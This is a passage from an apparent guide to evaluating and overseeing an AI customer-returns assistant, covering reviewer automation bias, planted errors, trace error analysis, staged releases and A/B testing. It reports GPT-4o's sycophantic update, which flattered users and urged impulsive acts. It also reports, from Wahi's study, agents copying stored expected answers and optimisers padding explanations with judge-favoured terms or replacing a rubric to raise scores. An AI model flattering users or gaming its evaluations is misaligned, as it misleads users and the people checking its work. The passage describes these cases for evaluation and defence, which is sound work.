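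Human oversight can work. Green acknowledges a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. When a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores, they were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They had other information about each case, which many reviewers in laboratory studies lack. Vaccaro and colleagues reject the conclusion that people should stay out of such decisions. They want researchers to look for better ways to divide the work between people and AI, and they note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation.

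Another reply is that most failures come from bad working conditions. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work which argues that, besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to judge the output, time to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. On this view, the policies Green criticises require too little.

Both sides reject a reviewer in name only, but they disagree about what to do until there is evidence. Green would hold back the algorithm, while a defender might release it with a reviewer and improve the review over time. The defender's approach seems reasonable for kettle refunds, because the shop can reverse most mistakes, but it is much harder to defend for decisions about benefits or bail. The EU duties described earlier require trained overseers with the authority to step in, but they don't set a minimum catch rate, so an organisation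 could meet them with reviewers who miss most errors.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Green and others suggest that reviewers make a preliminary judgement before they see the recommendation. At the shop, a reviewer could read Ms Tan's messages and pick the order from a list. The software would then show the assistant's choice and highlight any difference. A reviewer who had picked the coffee machine would notice that the assistant was about to refund a kettle.

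Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians got the AI's opinion first and others used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Judging first also takes longer, so the shop might reserve it for large refunds and customers with several orders.

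Even if it doesn't reduce bias, it also gives the shop a record of what people would have decided without the assistant. The shop needs that record to find out whether the advice helps or harms.

### Showing the sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from an LLM system called CORA with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

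The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, even though they had all committed to an answer first. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

The sources had opposite effects depending on whether CORA was right:

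| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions. Every physician saw sources, so the study can't show whether physicians would have done better without them. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have rated its sources more generously. Even so, a citation that appears to support a wrong answer is dangerous, and an LLM can easily produce one.

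Machine-written explanations have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is another reason for the approval screen to show Ms Tan's messages and both of her orders. The assistant's explanation of why it chose the kettle would probably sound convincing without helping the reviewer check the choice.

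Another option is to warn reviewers about particular answers. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the gain may have come from only one. The traffic light also can't flag errors that all three LLMs share with ChatGPT.

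### Planting errors

Reviewers who almost never see an error may stop looking for one. Airport security services deal with this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens, and the shop could do something similar:

1. A tester takes real proposals from the assistant and introduces plausible errors, such as the wrong order or a deadline counted from the purchase date.
2. The software mixes them into the normal queue, at times the reviewers can't predict.
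3. It blocks every planted case after the reviewer's decision, so no money moves and no customer receives a false message.
4. Reviewers learn straight away whether they caught the error, and the shop records the result by type of error.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of about ±13 points. With 200 planted errors at the same catch rate, the margin is about ±6 points. At three minutes a case, reviewing 50 planted errors takes two and a half hours.

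Planting errors is better established as a way to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it. Biro and colleagues showed that planted errors can expose a low catch rate, but they didn't test whether reviewers improve when they expect such errors. Obvious fakes, such as a $9,000 refund for a toaster, will inflate the catch rate, so the shop should build most of its planted cases from mistakes the assistant has really made. It should also tell staff in advance that the programme exists. Punishing individuals over the results would encourage reviewers to reject anything slightly unusual, which would spoil more correct answers.

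### Limiting the workload

Every unnecessary case uses up a reviewer's attention. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, which gave staff more to read. Penda had a similar problem in early tests of AI Consult. Clinicians could begin to ignore alerts when the threshold was too low, so Penda stopped the tool from raising red alerts over minor gaps in a patient's history.

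These are reasons to send reviewers fewer cases, but they don't show how many cases a person can handle well. The shop can find out by planting errors and comparing what share of them reviewers catch at different speeds. For example, reviewers might catch 70% at 20 cases an hour and 45% at 40. If every case goes to review and errors are equally common at both speeds, the faster pace catches 18 errors in the time the slower one catches 14, but it misses more than half of the errors. To keep the slower pace, the shop has to hire more people or review fewer cases, and it should make that choice openly instead of leaving reviewers to speed up.

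### The power to overrule

A reviewer also needs to be able to reject a refund without extra work. If rejecting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature while approving it takes one click, busy people will approve. The shop's reviewer should also see a refund before the assistant has promised it. Penda first tried running its checks when a patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda then moved the checks to when the clinician finished filling in a field.

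People with authority can still make bad decisions, as the ignored red alerts show. The shop should therefore check a sample of rejections as well as approvals, and ask reviewers for a short reason when they overrule the assistant. One click on a list of reasons would be enough, since a longer form would discourage reviewers from overruling it.

### Testing the reviewed system as a whole

These measurements can't replace a test of the assistant and its reviewers working together. Multiplying a routing rate by a catch rate gives the correct share of errors caught only if the catch rate applies to the errors that reach reviewers, which may be the difficult ones. A second reviewer may also help less than expected. Two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if they missed errors independently, but both are likely to miss a plausible mistake.

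The shop needs to measure how the assistant alone, staff alone, and the assistant with review perform on comparable cases. It should decide the correct outcome of each case beforehand, and nobody should handle the same case twice. Whoever grades the final outcomes shouldn't know which group produced them. Reviewers should work with their usual screen, queue and time pressure.

Suppose the shop tests 400 cases and the assistant gets 40 of them wrong:

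| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 355 | 5 |
| Assistant wrong | 26 | 14 |

The assistant alone gets 10% of cases wrong, and review cuts that to 4.75%. Reviewers corrected 26 wrong answers and spoiled 5 right ones. McNemar's test, which the shop used to compare prompts, gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for these counts, so the improvement is almost certainly real. If staff working alone got 24 of 400 similar cases wrong, or 6%, the reviewed system would look slightly better, but a difference of five errors could easily be chance. The shop might still prefer the reviewed system because it is faster.

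Reviewers in this test caught 65% of the wrong cases, with a margin of about ±15 points, which is wide because only 40 cases were wrong. Adding planted errors would narrow the margin, but if half the cases were faulty, reviewers would become more suspicious than they are at work. The shop can instead keep errors close to their normal frequency and run the test for longer. It could also follow Penda and run the assistant in shadow mode for some staff, logging its proposals without showing them, while the others review proposals as usual.

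The test should measure what happens to customers. Penda's clinicians kept better records with AI Consult, but their patients didn't clearly recover more often. Similarly, the shop's reviewers might write excellent notes and still send Ms Tan $45 for the wrong item.

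## Learning from use after release

Customers will bring cases that nobody thought of, however carefully the shop tests its assistant and reviewers. The assistant stores a trace of every conversation, so the shop can find any failures, fix their causes and add those cases to its tests.

### From a wrong refund to a regression test

Mr Haddad ordered two irons at $60 each, one for himself and one for his sister. His own leaks, so he asks for a refund. The assistant finds the order and offers "a refund of $120 for your iron order". He accepts, and the assistant pays it. The order is his, the amount is under $200 and he agreed to it, so no check stops the payment. He has been refunded $60 too much, and he has no reason to complain.

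The returns manager finds the mistake while reading a random sample of 200 traces from that week. Practitioners call this kind of reading error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe it roughly like this:

1. Someone who knows the job reads each trace and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. At first it is enough to note the first failure, because an early error often causes the later ones. The manager writes, "Offered the order total. Only one iron was faulty."
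2. The reader groups similar notes into categories and counts them. An LLM can help with this.
3. After the first 30 traces, an AI agent searches the rest for likely examples of the same failures, and the reader accepts or rejects its suggestions.
4. The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing categories. A pool of about 100 varied traces is a reasonable size to work with.

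The categories come from reading the traces. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data, and describes a tool that rechecks earlier traces whenever the reader adds a category. This helps with criteria drift, since the manager may have passed several refunds like Mr Haddad's before noticing the pattern.

Suppose the 200 conversations contain 14 failures:

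| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Promised the money too soon | 5 |
| Refunded the whole order instead of the faulty item | 4 |
| Left a question unanswered | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

Four failures in 200 is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%, so between 50 and 500 customers a week may be getting refunds for items they are keeping. The shop can make this estimate only because the sample was random. Husain and Shankar's third step is good for finding failures but not for estimating how often they happen.

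Langfuse, which makes software for storing and grading traces, recommends deciding for each category whether to fix it, measure it with an automatic grader or just monitor it. The shop should fix this one. The developer finds that the order lookup gives the model the order's total but not the price of each item, so the model offers to refund the total. The developer adds item prices to the lookup and has ordinary code calculate the refund from the item and the quantity. Telling the model to refund only the faulty item would not be enough, because it would still lack the item's price.

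Once staff know the cause, they can also find the other affected customers. Code can list every past refund that equals the total of a multi-item order, and staff can check which of those customers returned only part of their order.

Finally, the manager turns the trace into a scenario. An invented customer has bought two irons, one of which leaks. The scenario passes only if the database shows one refund of $60 and no other change. The shop first runs it several times on the old version. If the old version always passes, the scenario has not reproduced the fault. Two more scenarios test whether the fix works beyond this one case. In one, both irons leak and the correct refund is $120. In the other, the order contains a toaster and a kettle.

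### Which conversations to read

In that sample, the manager had to read about 14 conversations to find each failure. Signals from customers and staff can help identify conversations that are more likely to contain one. *Steal our eval setup* (2026) describes how Langfuse monitors its own documentation chatbot for users who disagree with an answer, ask about something out of scope, curse or complain, or are clearly frustrated. Langfuse uses judge models to check for the first three.

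Each signal favours some failures over others:

| Signal | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | Refusals and irritating conversations | Errors the customer hasn't noticed or benefits from |
| Complaints | Missing money and other costly errors | Small losses, and customers who give up |
| Takeovers by staff | Conversations in which the assistant got stuck | Confident mistakes |
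| Random sample | Any frequent failure the reader can recognise | Rare failures |

Ratings can also give a badly distorted picture of how many customers are unhappy. Few people leave one. At Sunday, the lawn-care company, 8–10% of users gave feedback, according to hamel.dev. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly customers are dissatisfied and 30% of them leave a rating, compared with 6% of the satisfied ones:

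| | Customers | Leave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 1,000 | 300 |
| Satisfied | 9,000 | 540 |
| Total | 10,000 | 840 |

The share of negative ratings is 300 / 840, or 36%, although only 10% of customers are dissatisfied. If dissatisfied customers are k times as likely to leave a rating, and o is the observed share of negative ratings, the true share is

o / (o + k × (1 − o))

With k = 5, this gives 0.357 / (0.357 + 5 × 0.643), or 10%. However, the shop rarely knows k, and k can change. If a friendlier rating button doubled the response rate among satisfied customers to 12%, the share of negative ratings would fall to 22% with no change in the assistant.

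Even if every customer left a rating, the ratings would measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Mr Haddad would probably give a thumbs-up, while a customer whom the assistant correctly refuses on day 31 might give a thumbs-down.

The shop can still use signals if it also reads some conversations that have no signal. Suppose 500 of the week's 10,000 conversations carry a warning signal, and the manager reads 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,500. If 30 of the first group and 3 of the second are failures, the estimate is 500 × 30% + 9,500 × 3% = 435 failures, or about 4.4% of all conversations. About two-thirds of these failures are in conversations with no signal, so a manager who read only flagged conversations would miss them.

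### Releasing a new version in stages

The repaired assistant is a new version and may have new faults. The shop can limit the damage by releasing it in three stages.

In the first stage, the new version runs in shadow mode beside the existing process, as at Penda. Customers don't see the replies it drafts, and its refund tool works on a copy of the database. The shop can compare the drafts with what actually happened and look for crashes, delays and wrong amounts. The new version can process all 10,000 weekly conversations, including the five or so that report an electric shock. Shadow mode tests single replies better than whole conversations, because if the new version would have asked a different question, nobody knows what the customer would have answered.

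In the second stage, a small share of customers use the new version, so the shop can now see how they respond and whether the real payment tool works. If 5% of customers get it for a week, that is about 500 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred will almost certainly occur at least once, though somebody still has to notice it. The chance that any of the 500 will include a report of a shock is only 22%, so a week without problems is little evidence that the new version handles rare cases well.

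In the third stage, the shop assigns customers at random to the old or new version and compares the results, which is called an A/B test. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a new version may be more patient than the rest. Each customer should stay with one version, or a problem from the first conversation could count against the other version in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the complaint rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

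n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 4% to 3% takes about 5,300 conversations per version, or slightly more than a week of the shop's traffic. An A/B test can therefore show modest changes in common outcomes, which the first two stages can't do reliably. It won't detect an error that customers don't complain about unless the shop measures that error separately.

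### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in tests and ratings, but it made the model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

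The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, so the model learned to write more of what people liked. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

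The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI includes the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests. A model trained partly to please users is likely to get good ratings from them. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The shop would run the same risk if it tuned its assistant on customer ratings, since customers like refunds even when the policy doesn't allow them.

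OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let users opt in to an early trial.

This one case doesn't show that testers' instincts should always win, and OpenAI doesn't say how often similar unease turned out to be unfounded. It is better to treat unease as a reason to delay and look further. The shop could ask a worried tester for the conversations that felt wrong, write scenarios like them and compare the old and new versions.

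### When a judge model steers the improvements

An automatic prompt optimiser can run much of the improvement loop, with a judge model grading each new version. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what went wrong over several months of running such loops. The September 2026 study covers ten evaluation suites, most with fewer than 20 cases and the largest with 100. Nine dealt with contracts and compliance, and one rated code quality.

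Wahi found eleven kinds of failure. Some came from the judge's own biases, and others from faulty scoring code, wrong reference labels or cheating. Four examples show how a score can improve when the application does not:

| What happened | What the score showed | What was really going on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found stored results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers | 100% on 47 contract cases | The same agent scored 68.1% without access to the files |
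| The optimiser filled explanations with terms the judge favoured | The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no better at identifying defects |
| A data error labelled contracts without required tax clauses as compliant | Agreement with the labels improved | The optimiser had deleted correct tax rules from the prompt |
| The optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder | The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | Code was giving every item 3 out of 5 because it could no longer read the judge's scores |

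A wrong grade can do lasting damage when an optimiser uses it, because the optimiser changes the application to earn more grades like it. If a person reads the grade once, the only result is one wrong number.

Four rewrites of the code-quality judge's rubric brought no overall gain in agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that Wahi had calibrated to human scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

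Wahi's remedy is to let the judge advise while fixed rules decide. It has five layers:

1. Agents run in an isolated environment with no access to stored answers.
2. One LLM diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and a third grades the draft. None of them can apply it.
3. Code limits the number of edits and examples, rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still works and the output format is unchanged. The grading LLM can't overrule a rejection.
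4. The software sets some cases aside at the start, never shows them to the LLMs and reports only the total score on them.
5. Each suite includes a canary case, which no honest agent can pass. A perfect score therefore triggers an investigation.

After applying a change, the software reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen.

Wahi counts 13 changes that these checks rejected or reversed over about 50 rounds. The grading LLM had approved six of them, but they lowered the score when the software ran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. An LLM can't reliably predict what a proposed change will do by reading it.

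The study is good evidence that such failures happen, but weaker evidence that the five layers prevent them. It did not run the same loops without the checks for comparison, and every model came from one family. The 13 interventions include the placeholder rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The layers also have a gap, because terms that raise the judge's scores will raise them on the held-out cases too. People would have to grade some of those cases to detect the inflated scores.

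In one possible canary for the returns assistant, the order record shows that a customer paid $60, but the stored answer is a refund of $61.37. An assistant that refunds exactly $61.37 has had access to the stored answer. The shop should exclude this case from the pass rate.

### From good answers to better outcomes

An assistant can answer well without helping its users much. The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, a guide for development organisations from the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and IDinsight, therefore separates four questions. According to *About this playbook*, teams should ask whether the AI system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they know and do, and whether their lives improve as a result. After a poor result on one question, the team may need to return to an earlier one.

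The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies that the center published in December 2026. Its separate post *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* gives measured results for FarmerChat, an advice service for small farmers. Digital Green, the organisation behind FarmerChat, reports about 1.6 million users in six countries.

| Question | What Digital Green found |
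|---|---|
| Does the model perform? | On one set of crop questions, further training raised average recall, a measure of how many of the correct responses the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
| Do people use the product? | Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. Waiving data charges with one phone company went with a 31% increase in queries |
| Do they act on it? | In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had taken practical action on their farm |
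| Do their lives improve? | Randomised trials are under way |

A recall just above 0.5 is a large improvement but still misses many correct responses, and progress was uneven between crops. The 31% increase is an association, so something else may have contributed to it. The survey relies on farmers' own reports, and farmers who act on bad advice would also answer yes. Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote the post, which makes clear that the survey can't replace a trial.

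Some usage figures are hard to interpret. FarmerChat users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were interested or confused. Similarly, a short conversation with the returns assistant may mean that the customer got a quick refund or gave up.

A trial takes time, and the product may change before it ends. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests first checking that the product works, then measuring its impact once as a baseline. After that, the team runs A/B tests on changes, using quicker measures in place of the final outcome where necessary, and repeats the impact study when the users, the product or the world have changed enough to warrant it. For the shop, the outcome that matters is whether customers got the right amount of money, which it can check in its accounts a month later.

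### What the traces don't show

The main weakness of learning from use is that some failures are hard to see in the traces or leave none. Mr Haddad's overpayment at least left a record that a reader could check. A customer who is wrongly told that the return period has ended may believe it, close the chat and throw the kettle away. The trace looks like a polite, successful refusal unless the reader checks the delivery date. People who never start a conversation leave no trace. Digital Green learned from interviews, not chat logs, that low trust was making women farmers cautious about the service. The shop could similarly phone a few customers who returned goods without using the assistant.

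A scenario set made of past failures also becomes a poor measure of quality, because the assistant may pass nearly all of it while new kinds of failure go unnoticed. To estimate the current failure rate, the shop needs a separate random sample of recent conversations, which it should replace regularly.

Customers' requests can change even when the assistant doesn't. A holiday sale brings more requests about gifts, and a faulty batch of kettles brings more safety reports. The shop should track how often each kind of request occurs and how often the assistant fails at it. If the overall failure rate rises while the rate for each kind stays the same, customers are making more of the kinds of request that fail more often, and the latest prompt probably didn't cause the increase.

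Traces also contain names, addresses and whatever else customers type, such as an illness that explains a late return. The shop should limit access to the people who need it, remove identifying details where possible and set a date for deleting the traces. Deletion limits error analysis, because nobody can recheck last year's conversations for a pattern discovered today. But the manager can rewrite a trace as a regression test with an invented customer and keep the test after the trace is deleted. Wahi's rules for examples in prompts are a useful model, since they require using placeholders for names and dates and reconstructing the pattern instead of copying sentences. Removing details can, however, remove the cause of a failure. If the fault depended on a delivery date at the end of a month, a random new date could hide it. This is another reason to run the rewritten scenario on the old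 version, to check that it still fails.

### Changing the scope

Evidence from use can show that the written scope is too wide or too narrow. The shop should act faster when the scope is too wide. When the manager found four refunds for whole orders in 200 conversations, the shop could use a line of code to send every order with more than one item to staff that same day, without waiting for a repair. This takes some staff time, and the shop can undo it once the repaired version has passed its tests. If the failures have no fixable cause, or could injure someone, the shop should make the exclusion permanent and add it to the written scope.

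Widening the scope needs more evidence, because new mistakes will reach customers. Suppose the assistant passes staff 300 requests a week about washing machines, which are currently out of scope. If staff nearly always settle them by applying the ordinary returns policy, washing machines are a good candidate to add. If staff often disagree or have to make exceptions, the shop needs a clearer policy first.

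The shop could then run the assistant in shadow mode on two weeks of these requests. If experts found no failures in 600 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.5%, assuming the two weeks were typical and the experts missed nothing. A small share of customers could try the assistant next. It could begin by answering questions about whether and how to return a washing machine. Staff would still approve most of the refunds, because a washing machine usually costs more than $200.
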